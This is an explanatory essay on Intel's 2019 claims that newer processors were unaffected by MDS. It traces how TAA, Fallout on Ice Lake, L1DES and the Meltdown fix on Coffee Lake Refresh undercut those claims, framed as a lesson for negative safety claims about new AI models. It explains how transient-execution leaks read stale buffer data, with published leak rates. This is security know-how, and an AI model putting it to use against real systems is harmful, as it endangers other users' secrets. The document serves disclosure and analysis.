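# When a vendor says a newer system is "not affected": Intel's MDS record and safety claims about new AI models

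## What Intel said in May 2019 and what the statement covered

Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) is a group of leaks in Intel processors that let a program read fragments of data belonging to other programs, the operating system, or another customer's virtual machine on the same server. Intel disclosed MDS on 14 May 2019. The affected products went back about a decade, but Intel said its newest processors already had protection built into the hardware. Within fourteen months, researchers had published related leaks on Cascade Lake and Ice Lake, two processor lines that Intel had described as unaffected.

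A negative claim is a statement that a system does not have a given weakness or behaviour. The successor is the newer product or model that the claim concerns. Companies routinely make negative claims when they replace something flawed, and AI developers now make them about new models. Intel's are unusually good to study because the company specified its claim down to a single bit inside the chip, and outsiders could buy the chip and test it.

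### The wording, and when Ice Lake joined the list

In a press statement quoted in The Register's *Buffer the Intel flayer* (2019), an Intel spokesperson said that MDS was already addressed in hardware in "many of our recent 8th and 9th Generation Intel Core processors" and in the 2nd Generation Xeon Scalable family, the server line code-named Cascade Lake. Intel's own explanation of the flaws, reproduced in CNX Software's *More Intel Processor HW Security Flaws. Meet Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS)*, referred to "select" 8th and 9th generation processors and said that Intel expected all its future processors to include hardware protection.

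Tom's Hardware's *Intel's New Spectre-Like Flaw Affects Chips Made Since 2008* (2019), published on the day of the disclosure, left out the word "select" from Intel's statement and treated all 8th and 9th generation chips as exceptions. But Intel's table of affected processors includes 8th generation chips with no hardware protection against MDS.

The May statement did not name Ice Lake, the 10th generation Core line for laptops, which had yet to launch, but its forecast covered the chips. By 1 August 2019, Intel had listed its security fixes for Sunny Cove, the core design inside Ice Lake. Cutress (2019) printed the list in *The Ice Lake Benchmark Preview*, and every MDS entry had "Hardware" in the solution column. Cutress remarked that Intel would not say which fixes were in the silicon and which were in firmware, and thought the difference mattered little on a new chip. In the summer of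 2020, Daniel Moghimi, the Worcester Polytechnic Institute researcher who found the Ice Lake leak, still cited Intel lists that showed Ice Lake as unaffected in the references of *Data Sampling on MDS-resistant 10th Generation Intel Core (Ice Lake)* (Moghimi, 2020).

### How discarded work gives away data

A processor that carried out one instruction at a time, in order, would spend much of its time waiting for memory, so modern processors work ahead. *New Models for Understanding and Reasoning about Speculative Execution Attacks* (He, Hu and Lee, 2020) describes two techniques they use. The processor starts an instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, regardless of program order, but makes the results final only in program order. It also predicts what will happen, for example that the program will take a certain branch or that an instruction will not cause an error. Most predictions are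 right. When one is wrong, the processor discards the work that relied on it. Work that a processor does ahead of time and then discards is called transient execution.

When a processor discards work, it restores everything a program is supposed to be able to see. It does not restore the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, because programs are not supposed to see the cache. But a program can measure how long data takes to arrive. Data arrives faster from the cache than from elsewhere, so the program can find out which locations earlier work touched, even if that work was discarded.

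He and colleagues split every attack of this type into two parts. In the first, transient instructions access a secret before the processor has finished checking whether the access is allowed. In the second, those instructions change the cache in a way that depends on the secret, and the attacker later detects the change by timing cache accesses. A defence has to block one of the two parts. They consider the second a poor target because the cache is only one of many channels that could leak the secret, and nobody can close them all.

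MDS is distinctive in where the leaked data comes from. Intel's *Microarchitectural Data Sampling* (2021) lists three sources, all small structures inside the processor. A store buffer holds data on its way to memory, so that the program can continue without waiting for the write to finish. A fill buffer collects incoming data when the first-level cache does not have it. A load port carries data into the registers where the processor does its arithmetic. The processor constantly reuses all three without wiping them between uses, so old contents remain until new contents replace them.

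Suppose a program issues a load (a request to read memory) that is bound to fail, perhaps because the program has no permission to read that address. Other instructions are already waiting for the value, and under certain conditions the processor gives them whatever is in the buffer before it detects the failure. That data may be left over from a different program. The processor then cancels the load but doesn't remove the mark those instructions left in the cache. Because the program never officially receives a wrong value, such a flaw can go unnoticed for years in ordinary use.

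An attacker has little control over which data leaks. The buffers hold far less than the first-level cache and their contents change quickly, so an attacker may have to collect and sift a great deal of data. The Register compared the technique to eavesdropping rather than cracking a safe. Intel rated three of the vulnerabilities as medium in severity and one as low, with scores from 3.8 to 6.5, and said they were difficult to exploit outside a laboratory. The academics who had found the leaks were more concerned. Their paper on ZombieLoad, one of the MDS attacks, reports monitoring a browser's behaviour and extracting encryption keys.

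Many Intel cores run two threads at once, a feature called hyper-threading, and the two threads share the fill buffers and load ports. An attacker on one thread can therefore sample a victim's data as the other thread moves it through them. The store buffer is divided between the threads, but when one thread goes to sleep, its entries are reassigned to the other.

### Meltdown's fix came first

Researchers had disclosed an earlier leak of this type, Meltdown, in January 2018. It let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory through the first-level cache. Moghimi writes that MDS exploits the same root cause, and that its discovery showed the problem extended beyond that cache.

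Intel's hardware answer to Meltdown was well under way by then. In March 2018 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, announced that the company had redesigned parts of the processor to put "protective walls" between applications and the more privileged levels of the system, as bit-tech's *Intel details Spectre, Meltdown silicon fixes* reported. The first products to have them would be Cascade Lake and the 8th generation Core processors, due in the second half of the year. So Cascade Lake was the showpiece for the Meltdown fix before it became one for the MDS fix. March 2018 is also the month in which, according to Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology, Gruss and colleagues first reported leakage from the fill buffers to Intel. (Intel says its own staff identified the MDS flaws first.)

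Intel limits MDS to methods that use structures other than the first-level cache. This excludes Meltdown and a related vulnerability from the summer of 2018, L1 Terminal Fault, also called Foreshadow. Intel lists four MDS vulnerabilities, each with its own CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

| CVE | Intel's name | Source of the stale data | Researchers' names |
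|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-12126 | Microarchitectural Store Buffer Data Sampling (MSBDS) | Store buffers | Fallout |
| CVE-2018-12130 | Microarchitectural Fill Buffer Data Sampling (MFBDS) | Fill buffers | ZombieLoad, RIDL |
| CVE-2018-12127 | Microarchitectural Load Port Data Sampling (MLPDS) | Load ports | RIDL |
| CVE-2019-11091 | Microarchitectural Data Sampling Uncacheable Memory (MDSUM) | Any of the three | |

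MDSUM involves memory set up so that the cache never keeps a copy of it. Its contents still travel through the same three structures and leak from them in the same ways.

In the kernel documentation for Linux, the operating system on most servers, *Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS) mitigation* describes MDS as a family of attacks on internal buffers and calls each member a variant. Both terms are useful beyond processors. A hazard family is a group of weaknesses or behaviours that share a cause or an effect, whether or not anyone has found and named every member. A variant is one member, reached in its own way. A list can include only the variants somebody has found, so a list of four doesn't establish how many exist.

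### Which chips the claim was about

Even for the four listed entries, you can't tell from the product line's name whether a given chip has the fix. Intel revises its processor designs, and each numbered revision is called a stepping. According to Intel's table, Cascade Lake chips at stepping 5 are vulnerable to the store-buffer and load-port leaks, while those at steppings 6 and 7 are vulnerable to none of the MDS leaks. Some 8th and 9th generation Core chips show the same split between earlier and later steppings.

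The half-protected steppings are also all free of the fill-buffer leak. According to Intel's guidance, a processor that reports immunity to Meltdown and L1 Terminal Fault is immune to that leak too. The earlier fix had closed one of the four routes and left the rest open.

One buyer ran into this ten days after the disclosure. Wang (2019), in *Is 2nd Generation Intel(R) Xeon(R) Processors (Formerly Cascade Lake) affected by MDS*, asked the Linux developers' mailing list why a Cascade Lake machine at the cloud company IONOS showed up as vulnerable when Intel said the fix was in the hardware. Wang wanted to buy Cascade Lake if it had the protection, and found the public information "quite limited and misleading". Another developer, Tony Luck, replied within hours that stepping 5 was a preproduction version and the fix began with stepping 6. Intel's announcement was not false here, but it was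 too general for someone checking a particular machine.

### What the fix does, and the bit that reports it

Intel describes two designs for the hardware fix. In most of the protected processors, a load that fails passes on a zero instead of the stale data. In others, the instructions waiting for the data do not run. Both designs act only when a load fails. Intel does not describe the processor emptying its buffers, so the old data presumably stays in them, and the fix blocks one way for it to leak.

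For older processors, Intel issued new microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor through which the company can repair some hardware faults after sale. The new microcode gives the operating system a command that overwrites the buffers. The operating system has to issue it whenever the processor passes from trusted to less trusted code, for instance when it returns from the system's own work to an application. This slows the processor. The Register expected a performance loss of about 3 per cent on a web-browsing benchmark and 8 to 9 per cent on a storage benchmark. The ZombieLoad researchers said that owners of existing processors also had to switch off hyper-threading, which Intel disputed. An unaffected processor therefore had financial value to its owner, apart from security, because it avoided these slowdowns.

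The operating system reads a bit called MDS_NO to find out whether its processor is affected. A value of 1 indicates that the processor is free of the four MDS vulnerabilities, and Intel's guidance is that software should use this bit to decide whether to overwrite the buffers. Linux does so. The copy of the Linux guide to MDS hosted by Android lists processors with the bit set as not vulnerable, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, the clearing stays off on unaffected processors. Linux also treats the MDS variants as a single vulnerability because they share the same remedy, so it turns the clearing on or off for all of them together.

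MDS_NO is thus a negative claim that software acts on without a person reading it. A cautious administrator may leave the software protection running even if a press release wrongly says it isn't needed, but if the bit is wrongly set, the operating system turns the protection off on machines that need it and reports to the administrator that they are safe. Intel later acknowledged that early Ice Lake processors had the bit set when they should not have, and it records the error in the specification update for the line, Intel (2024). The bit can also change during a processor's life. Intel notes that a microcode update can add a protection to a processor already in use, and advises software to read the bits again after loading an update.

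### Two ways to read "not affected"

Intel's guidance page, which the company has revised since 2019, defines an MDS_NO value of 1 to mean that the processor is not affected by MFBDS, MSBDS, MLPDS or MDSUM. On this narrow reading, the negative claim covers only those four vulnerabilities.

A few lines later on the same page, Intel says software need not overwrite the buffers on such a processor because "none of these data buffers are vulnerable to exposure on such parts". That is a different and much bigger claim. On this broad reading, the buffers no longer leak across security boundaries by any route, including routes nobody has found yet.

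The second follows from the first only if the four entries cover every way of getting stale data out of the buffers, and Intel gives no argument that they do. Even if the sentence was loosely drafted and Intel meant only what its definition covers, its advice to software depends on the broad reading. Overwriting a buffer removes the data, so it helps against a leak from that buffer largely regardless of how the leak works. When TAA, another route to the same buffers, was discovered on Cascade Lake, Intel offered overwriting them as one of the remedies. An operating system that stops overwriting the buffers because four particular routes are closed loses that protection against other routes.

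People use "MDS" in both senses, so the name doesn't settle which reading is right. In May 2019 Intel said that MDS consisted of four related techniques, and a later version of the text says four closely related CVEs. Intel's technical document instead defines MDS by the structures involved, which sounds more like a whole class of attacks than a list. Moghimi calls TAA an MDS attack. Intel agrees that TAA affects the same structures but gives it a separate CVE number and reporting bit, TAA_NO.

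There is a decent case for the narrow reading. A company can test for the routes it knows about, but no test can establish that there are no others. A claim tied to four catalogue numbers also has a definite meaning, and an outsider can refute it by making any one of the four work on a supposedly unaffected chip. Still, a customer whose encryption key leaks has lost it whichever catalogue number the attack falls under, and Wang asked the mailing list whether the protection was in place, without mentioning which entries it covered. Intel had evidence for the narrow claim at most, while customers and operating systems relied on something closer to the broad one.

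Intel's claim was false for both processor lines if it is read broadly, but only for Ice Lake if it is read narrowly. The leak that Moghimi found on Ice Lake was a form of MSBDS, one of the four vulnerabilities on Intel's original list. The narrow claim holds for Cascade Lake because TAA is not one of the four, and the consolidated table that Intel published in April 2025 still lists production Cascade Lake as "Not Affected" under the store-buffer, fill-buffer and load-port entries.

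## Cascade Lake: another route to the same buffers

The attack that got past Cascade Lake's protection relies on Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), a feature Intel has offered on some processors since 2013. When several threads of a program share data, each normally has to lock the data before changing it, so that the others never see a half-finished change. With TSX, a program can instead mark a stretch of code as a transaction. The processor runs the whole stretch and then makes all its changes to memory visible at once. If something interferes, the processor aborts the transaction and undoes its changes.

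### How an aborted transaction leaks data

Some aborts come from the code inside the transaction, such as an instruction that TSX doesn't support. Others come from outside, as when another thread writes to data that the transaction has already read and the transaction can no longer finish safely. Intel calls this second kind an asynchronous abort, and the leak it allows is TSX Asynchronous Abort (TAA).

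The processor takes a moment to carry out the abort, and loads inside the transaction keep running meanwhile. Intel (2019) explains in its guidance on TAA that an unfinished load may pick up data from the store buffers, fill buffers or load ports and pass it to the instructions waiting for it. MDS attacks read the same structures, and the attacker recovers the data through the cache in the same way.

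What differs is how the load goes wrong. In an MDS attack, the load itself is bound to fail. In TAA, the attacker's program reads its own memory, which it has every right to do, and makes the transaction around the load abort. Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues, in the November 2019 version of *ZombieLoad*, stress that the load is legitimate and that no error ever becomes visible to software. The Linux kernel's *TSX Async Abort (TAA) mitigation* likewise counts loads "with no fault or assist condition" among those that leak. (An assist is a detour through microcode for an operation that the hardware can't complete alone.)

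Intel's hardware fix for MDS acts only on loads that fail. A load in an aborting transaction hasn't failed in that sense, so presumably it doesn't trigger the fix. Only Intel can check this against the design. Schwarz and colleagues had a hypothesis about why stale data reaches these loads, but could neither prove nor disprove it. They also couldn't tell from their measurements whether the fill buffer was the only source.

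The TSX route, which stayed open, was also the most productive. Schwarz and colleagues timed their attacks on an older laptop processor. The version that reads a forbidden kernel address leaked 5.3 kilobytes a second with a true-positive rate of about 86 per cent, while the TSX version leaked 39.7 kilobytes a second at 99.99 per cent. Cyberus Technology is a security company whose staff were among the discoverers. Its *TSX Asynchronous Abort* points out that the earlier versions depended on how the operating system manages memory, while TAA works wherever TSX is available. VUSec, the systems security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, originally needed 24 hours to extract the scrambled form of a Linux machine's administrator password. According to *MDS*, the website where VUSec documents its attacks, one student used TAA to cut that to 30 seconds, and another later cut it to four seconds.

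Most older processors were already protected against TAA because, according to Intel, the buffer overwriting that operating systems do for MDS also works against TAA. Intel's table lists three processors that needed something more, and only if the chip supports TSX: Cascade Lake at steppings 6 and 7, Coffee Lake Refresh, and a late version of Whiskey Lake. These chips have the hardware fix for MDS, and their owners had heard in May 2019 that they could do without the kind of protection they needed in November.

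An administrator who distrusted the May statement could not simply have turned the overwriting back on. On these chips, the command that overwrites the buffers may need new microcode before it clears them. *Addendum 1 to RIDL* (van Schaik, Milburn et al., 2019) reports that Intel had no such microcode for Cascade Lake in May and supplied it in September.

Intel gave TAA its own CVE number "because it uses a new mechanism for the exploit", and its own reporting bit, TAA_NO. A processor is affected if it supports TSX and does not set that bit. A production Cascade Lake chip with TSX therefore reports that it is not affected by MDS, but it leaves TAA_NO unset, which means the same buffers can leak through TAA. TAA's severity score is 6.5, the same as for the worst MDS entries.

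### What Intel knew on 14 May

Two groups reported TAA independently. One was VUSec, which had found RIDL, one of the original MDS attacks, and the other was the ZombieLoad team, led from Graz University of Technology. Schwarz, Lipp, Moghimi and colleagues give the ZombieLoad team's dates on its website, *ZombieLoad Attack*, and VUSec keeps a longer timeline. Intel's advisory, *2019.2 IPU* (2019), confirms the month of each group's submission. In the table, a proof of concept is a working demonstration of an attack, and an embargo is an agreed period in which people who know of a vulnerability keep it from the public.

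| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2018 | VUSec sends Intel proofs of concept that include TAA | VUSec; Intel confirms the month |
| 23 April 2019 | The Graz team reports TAA | *ZombieLoad Attack*; the team's paper has 24 April |
| 10 May 2019 | The Graz team tells Intel that TAA works on Cascade Lake | *ZombieLoad Attack* |
| 12 or 13 May 2019 | Intel puts TAA under a new embargo | *ZombieLoad Attack* has the 12th, VUSec the 13th |
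| 14 May 2019 | MDS becomes public; Intel says Cascade Lake has a hardware fix | The Register |
| 3 July 2019 | Intel tells VUSec that it missed the proofs of concept of September 2018 | VUSec |
| 12 November 2019 | TAA becomes public | Intel |
| 27 January 2020 | Two further leaks, L1DES and VRS, become public | VUSec |

The embargo dates may differ by a day only because Intel approached the two groups separately. The order of events is the same on either date. Researchers told Intel about an attack that worked on Cascade Lake. Four days later, and at least a day after asking for silence about the attack, Intel told the public that Cascade Lake had hardware protection.

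The September 2018 submission is weaker grounds for criticizing Intel, because Cascade Lake was not yet on sale and VUSec's proof of concept targeted Intel processors in general and was not demonstrated on that chip. But Intel was preparing the chip for release, and running the submitted attacks on it would probably have exposed the problem. Nobody ran them because Intel's security response team had overlooked them. VUSec says Intel paid a bounty for the submission but sent no technical questions about it. In October 2019, VUSec also learned that Intel's own staff had not found TAA.

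In Intel's defence, four days is a short time to reproduce an attack and rewrite an announcement coordinated with partners around the world. According to the advisory, Intel confirmed the reports some unstated time after receiving them. That would explain why Intel had no remedy ready, but not why its press statement named the 2nd Generation Xeon Scalable family without reservation when Intel already took the report seriously enough to want it kept quiet. Possibly the people who wrote the statement did not know about the report, or Intel meant "MDS" to cover only the four listed entries. Customers would have had no way to tell whether either was true.

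### How the embargo changed the published evidence

In the summer of 2019, a buyer who didn't want to take Intel's word could have checked the academic papers. The May version of the ZombieLoad paper, by Schwarz, Van Bulck and colleagues (2019), has a table showing whether two variants of the attack worked on thirteen processors. One was a Xeon Gold 5218, a Cascade Lake server chip that the team had rented in the cloud. Neither variant worked on it, and the text lists Cascade Lake as one of three exceptions to the attack.

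All of that was accurate. In the November version, the table adds a third column, for the TSX variant, with a tick for the same Xeon Gold 5218. The team also renumbered the variants, so Variant 2 in the May paper is Variant 3 in the later one. The abstract of the November version states that Intel's hardware fixes were insufficient "despite Intel's claims". In May the team had known of the third variant for about three weeks but could not publish it, so independent researchers appeared to confirm Intel's claim when they had evidence against it. SecurityWeek's *Newer Intel CPUs Vulnerable to Variant 2 of ZombieLoad Attack* noted in November that the researchers had at first said some newer processors were not affected.

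VUSec made similar changes to its RIDL paper. The TAA results stayed in the main table, in a column headed "TSX", but at Intel's request the group removed the explanation of what the column meant. It also removed the explanation of a column on misaligned reads and its comments on a flaw in Intel's new microcode, and it held back its test suite. Van Schaik and colleagues write that the paper described the microcode update as Intel intended it to work. "We had to redact the paper to cover for them," the VUSec researchers later complained, as quoted in TechBeacon's *ZombieLoad is back*.

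The gap affected how the researchers described each other's work. In the November paper, Schwarz and colleagues present the TSX variant as the first and only attack to leak data on Cascade Lake, and mark RIDL in their comparison table as not working on processors with the MDS fix. VUSec had reported the same attack to Intel seven months before the Graz team did. Intel's advisory credits both groups, but someone who read only the two papers from May could not have learned that a second team had found the leak.

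### Did Intel fix the flaw or the examples?

On this basis, VUSec accused Intel more broadly of a "PoC-oriented" (proof of concept) approach, in which it blocked the demonstrations that researchers had submitted without working out the root cause. VUSec argued that a small change to a demonstration then gives a "new" vulnerability, with a new embargo and another long wait for a fix. The group had four main pieces of evidence, some stronger than others.

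The overlooked attachment shows how much the fix depended on the examples that reached Intel's engineers, although a clerical failure like this doesn't show how they think. If the processor had stopped stale data from leaving the buffers by any route, it would not have mattered whether anyone opened VUSec's files.

The second is the microcode for older processors. The new command was meant to overwrite the buffers with harmless data, but on several of the chips VUSec tested it overwrote them with other stale data, which could also be sensitive. Intel told VUSec that only its Skylake client processors had this bug. The Graz team also reported, on 16 May 2019, that attackers could get around the overwriting. Red Hat's *Intel November 2019 Microcode Update* (2019) lists incomplete fixes for the earlier MDS protections as a separate item, which supports VUSec's account. When VUSec tested Intel's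 next update in October 2019, it still saw leaks from proofs of concept that Intel had held since May.

L1D Eviction Sampling (L1DES) is the strongest of the four. The first-level cache regularly evicts old data to make room for new. Intel explains that on some processors the most recently evicted data can end up in an unused fill buffer, where MDS or TAA can read it. Clearing the buffers does little good if the cache then puts more secrets into them. The final manuscript of VUSec's RIDL paper said that a proper defence had to flush the whole cache first, but the group deleted that sentence before publication because Intel had not yet closed the leak. By its own account, VUSec then spent months trying to persuade Intel that the leak was real. Intel acknowledged it only after VUSec showed in October 2019 that the leak defeated the latest microcode. When L1DES became public on 27 January 2020,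 Intel (2020) expected to release updates "in the coming weeks". They came out in June, thirteen months after the first reports.

The last leak, Vector Register Sampling (VRS), is minor but fits VUSec's description closely. It exposes values from the registers that a processor uses to work on several numbers at once, including values that no program ever wrote to memory. VUSec found it by changing one line of a proof of concept it had sent to Intel on 11 May 2019. Intel gives it a low severity score of 2.8 and says an attacker can infer only partial values under complex conditions. Intel's page also describes a further variant with similar characteristics. VUSec didn't think much of either discovery as research and called both "more RIDL". Its point was that Intel should have covered them from the start.

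VUSec's charge is a little too harsh on the hardware and about right for the microcode. Van Schaik and colleagues had also set off the leak with alignment faults, which occur when a program reads data from an address that doesn't fit the required spacing. The silicon fix for Meltdown did not stop those attacks, but Intel's latest processors appeared to. So the MDS hardware fix went beyond the page faults that earlier fixes had dealt with. It seems to have covered more than one kind of failing load, but not loads that receive stale data without failing. With both the hardware and the microcode fixes, secrets stayed in the shared buffers, and Intel blocked ways of reading them.

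The case against the Cascade Lake claim rests on TAA, however, not L1DES. Intel says L1DES affects only a subset of the processors vulnerable to L1 Terminal Fault, and Cascade Lake has hardware protection against that flaw. The delay over L1DES is still a reason to criticize how Intel handles reports.

### Intel's reply

Intel gave TAA a separate number on the grounds that its mechanism is new. In the account from the university in Graz, *ZombieLoad 2.0 also attacks new processors and software patch*, Baustädter (2019) instead emphasized how little the attack code had changed, writing that a "minimally modified variant" was enough to reach the processors considered secure. Both descriptions can be right, because changing a few lines of code can send an attack along a quite different path through the hardware. A separate entry is also useful to owners, because switching TSX off stops TAA but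 not MDS, and chips without TSX were never vulnerable to TAA.

Intel justified its six months of silence by citing coordinated disclosure, the industry practice of publishing a vulnerability only once a remedy exists. In a statement printed in Engadget's *Intel fixes CPU security flaw it said was patched in May (updated)*, the company said it had always been "very public" about how it handles disclosures and took all reports seriously. It had a good reason to wait. In May 2019 owners of Cascade Lake machines had no microcode against TAA, so publishing the attack would have left them exposed with little they could do. Daniel Gruss of the Graz team accepted this. In the university's announcement he said publication had waited because Intel needed time to develop a counter-strategy, and Engadget reports his view that Intel's approach had improved "substantially" over the past year.

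VUSec came to nearly the opposite view of the same process. Intel had helped fund research at both institutions, so money doesn't obviously explain the difference. VUSec had waited fourteen months from submission to disclosure, compared with under seven for the Graz team, and had discovered partway through that Intel had not looked at what it sent. It also doubted that the flaw was still secret. According to Engadget, word had spread so far that people were telling the researchers about their own discovery.

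Coordinated disclosure justifies keeping quiet about an attack, but not giving an assurance that the attack contradicts. Intel could have protected the details of TAA and still claimed less, for example by saying that Cascade Lake had hardware protection against the four listed vulnerabilities and that research on related ones was continuing. Some attackers might have taken that as a hint, which is a real drawback, but the statement would not have identified any particular feature of the chip. Instead, the public heard "everything is fixed", as Cristiano Giuffrida of VUSec put it to Zetter (2019) of The New York Times, and his group knew that this was not accurate.

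Intel also says it isn't aware of any reported real-world exploits based on MDS or TAA, on a support page it reviewed as recently as May 2026 (Intel, 2019). The mistaken assurance may well have done very little harm. But the lack of reported exploits is weak evidence of this, because the attack might leave no traces in ordinary log files, according to *ZombieLoad Attack*. It also has no bearing on whether the assurance was true.

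### The claim on each reading

The narrow reading of Intel's statement holds for production Cascade Lake chips, and outside evidence also supports it. The Graz team tried its two published variants on the chip, and both failed. In its November paper, the team adds that neither RIDL nor Fallout, as published, affects the newest Cascade Lake stepping.

Still, the narrow claim is true partly by luck. VUSec reported TAA to Intel in the same month as the leaks that Intel later listed as MDS. If Intel's staff had noticed it then, they might have listed it as a fifth entry in May 2019, and Cascade Lake would have been "affected" from the first day. Or they might have given it a separate name on the grounds that its mechanism was different. Either way, Intel decided which attacks would count against its own claim, and when it made the claim, it already knew of one that the list left out.

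On the broad reading, the statement was false on the day Intel made it. By Intel's own account of TAA, all the structures that MDS reads can leak on these chips. Customers who relied on the statement ran machines for up to six months with the buffers exposed and the usual software protection switched off. Two teams had already done the research that contradicted the statement, and Intel had their reports, so it would be too generous to call it a reasonable claim that later research overturned. The embargo prevented both teams from correcting the record.

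## Ice Lake and Coffee Lake Refresh: a fix left off and a fix with a side effect

TAA, the attack that got past Cascade Lake's protection, does not work on Ice Lake. The leak that Moghimi published in July 2020 is a variant of Fallout, which Intel had listed in May 2019 as MSBDS, one of its four MDS vulnerabilities. Intel did not give the finding a new CVE number, and in its *Microarchitectural Data Sampling Advisory* (2019, since revised) it thanks Moghimi for a proof of concept for the original MSBDS entry on 10th generation Core processors. So by Intel's own classification, the claim is false even on the narrow reading.

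### How Fallout reads the store buffer

Fallout leaks data from the store buffer, which holds values waiting to be written to memory. When a program reads back a value it has just written, the processor has to supply the waiting value instead of the outdated one in memory, so it compares the address of each load with the addresses of the waiting writes. It first does a quick check of only the position within a page, a 4-kilobyte block of memory, and then normally compares the full addresses. A load that is bound to fail may have no valid full address to compare, in which case the processor accepts the partial match. The load then picks up a value that another program, or the operating system, wrote at the same position in a different page.

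*Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019), the preprint that announced the attack, traced this shortcut to a 2009 Intel patent, under which the full check in such a case "may be considered as a hit". An attacker can aim Fallout better than other MDS attacks by choosing the position. The team wrote a module for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that handled encryption keys. They tried ten random keys and recovered enough data within two minutes to reconstruct them.

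### The test on Ice Lake

Moghimi ran Transynther, a program that alters known attacks and tests the variants, on a Core i5-1035G1 laptop chip. It reported a leak after about 5,000 rounds. The chip was running the newest microcode supplied by the Linux distribution Ubuntu 18.04, dated September 2019. Moghimi then wrote a simpler version of the attack and ran it for two minutes under each of eleven microcode versions. Some of these came from a public collection because Intel does not officially release them all.

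| Microcode version | Date | Fastest leak, bytes per second | Leak without the speed-up, bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x32 (stock) | 5 July 2019 | 755 | 1.58 |
| 0x36 | 18 July 2019 | 530 | 0.62 |
| 0x46 | 5 September 2019 | 696 | 0.11 |
| 0x48 | 12 September 2019 | 620 | 0.59 |
| 0x50 | 27 October 2019 | 542 | 0.25 |
| 0x56 | 5 November 2019 | 751 | 0.08 |
| 0x5a | 19 November 2019 | 645 | 0.70 |
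| 0x66 | 9 January 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| 0x70 | 17 February 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| 0x82 | 22 April 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| 0x86 | 5 May 2020 | 0 | 0 |

The speed-up changes how the cache holds the target data before the attack, making the leak hundreds or thousands of times faster. Without it, version 0x56 leaked roughly ten bytes in two minutes, which a tester might easily have taken for noise. With it, the leak rates rise and fall from version to version with no trend, so Intel doesn't seem to have been closing the leak gradually. The leak was at full strength in the 19 November version and gone in the 9 January version.

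The test planted a known value and counted how often it came back, so these rates measure how readily the hardware leaks, not how fast an attacker could steal a password. The leak was narrower than the original Fallout because on Ice Lake it required a load that failed for lack of permission, either because the memory belonged to the operating system or because the program had the wrong protection key (a tag that restricts access to a page of memory).

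One chip is a small sample, but Intel accepted the result, which removed most of the doubt. Intel's list of processors affected by MDS now has a "Yes" under MSBDS, the store-buffer leak, for the U and Y laptop versions of Ice Lake. According to a note on the same page, any chip with this leak also has MDSUM, the leak of uncacheable memory, for data in that buffer. So two of the four original MDS vulnerabilities applied to a processor that was supposed to have none.

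### What had gone wrong

Intel gave Moghimi two explanations. Its security response team replied that Intel had not ported the MSBDS protection to Ice Lake correctly. In discussions, Intel engineers said that the protection was present in the hardware but disabled in early versions of these processors. Both explanations may describe the same mistake, with the circuits carried over from an earlier design but not switched on. Microcode alone stopped the leak, which fits this account, though only Intel can confirm it.

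Intel's 2019 list described Ice Lake's MDS fixes only as "Hardware". Its April 2025 table lists "Hardware + MCU" (hardware plus a microcode update) for MSBDS on the laptop chips. The addition matters because the hardware fix did nothing on machines with the early firmware.

Meanwhile, the chip's MDS_NO bit was wrongly set. Erratum ICL057 in Intel's specification update, a running list of the line's known defects, describes the bit as "incorrectly indicating full activation of all MDS" mitigations. Intel added the erratum in May 2020 and marks it as fixed.

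Intel's own guidance defines the bit to mean that the processor is *not affected*, but the erratum treats it as a report that the protections are *switched on*. A chip that lacks the faulty shortcut has no need for protection, whereas a chip that has the shortcut is unaffected only while its protection is working. "Not affected" covers both cases, and a customer could not tell which one applied to Ice Lake.

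Linux relies on MDS_NO, so the wrong value would have made it leave buffer clearing off on these laptops. Intel notes that the bit also indirectly affects remote attestation for SGX, a feature that runs sensitive code in a sealed area of the processor. Remote attestation lets a distant party check a machine's state before trusting it with secrets, and that party presumably received the wrong value too.

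Intel made a second negative claim about Ice Lake that depended on the first. In an attack called Load Value Injection, the attacker plants data for a victim's program to pick up. One form of the attack uses the MSBDS store-buffer flaw in reverse, and Moghimi points out that Intel had explicitly listed Ice Lake as not vulnerable to that form. The April 2025 table lists "Hardware + MCU" for the chip in the column on injecting stale data, so this claim, like the one about MSBDS, appears not to have held.

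### Intel had the fix before it had the report

Moghimi reported the leak on 27 March 2020. Intel finished its assessment on 5 May, and its advisory links to a public microcode release for Ice Lake tagged 8 May. At Intel's request, the finding stayed under embargo until 14 July so that laptop makers and their customers had time to install the updates. Intel paid Moghimi a bounty and credited him. The process went more smoothly than the handling of VUSec's reports the year before.

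Intel told Moghimi that it had developed the necessary patch in late November 2019, as part of microcode version 0x5C. That version is missing from Moghimi's table, but the results for the versions before and after it are consistent with Intel's account. Oddly, this means Intel had a fix about four months before an outsider told it about the problem. Perhaps someone at Intel noticed the inactive protection that autumn, but nobody told customers by correcting the public list. Or perhaps other changes turned the protection on, and nobody realised that it had been off.

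Either way, the fix had not reached all customers. In March 2020, an Ubuntu user with every update installed still had the September microcode and a chip that leaked data. Intel did acknowledge in the May specification update, two months before the embargo ended, that the bit was wrong. But the entry does not mention that data can leak, and it sits between a fault that makes displays flicker and one that misreports an overflow. Only a reader who already knew how software used the bit would have recognized a security problem.

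### Coffee Lake Refresh and the lost side benefit

The Ice Lake fix failed because it was not enabled. On Coffee Lake Refresh, the 9th generation Core desktop line from late 2018, the hardware fix for Meltdown worked but made the machine more vulnerable to Fallout.

Operating systems first defended against Meltdown in software, with kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), which gives an ordinary program a separate map of memory addresses that leaves out nearly all of the kernel's memory. Switching between this map and the kernel's takes time. The switch made on leaving the kernel also empties the store buffer, which happened to protect older machines against Fallout's attack on the kernel.

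Coffee Lake Refresh sets a bit called RDCL_NO to indicate that it is immune to Meltdown, and operating systems then leave KPTI off. KPTI could slow the system, so avoiding it was much of the hardware fix's appeal. But without KPTI, nothing emptied the store buffer when the processor left the kernel. On an i9-9900K running a fully updated Ubuntu in its default configuration, Minkin and colleagues could read values that the kernel had just written. The same attack worked on two older chips, a Skylake and a Kaby Lake, only when the kernel stayed in the program's memory map, as it does without KPTI.

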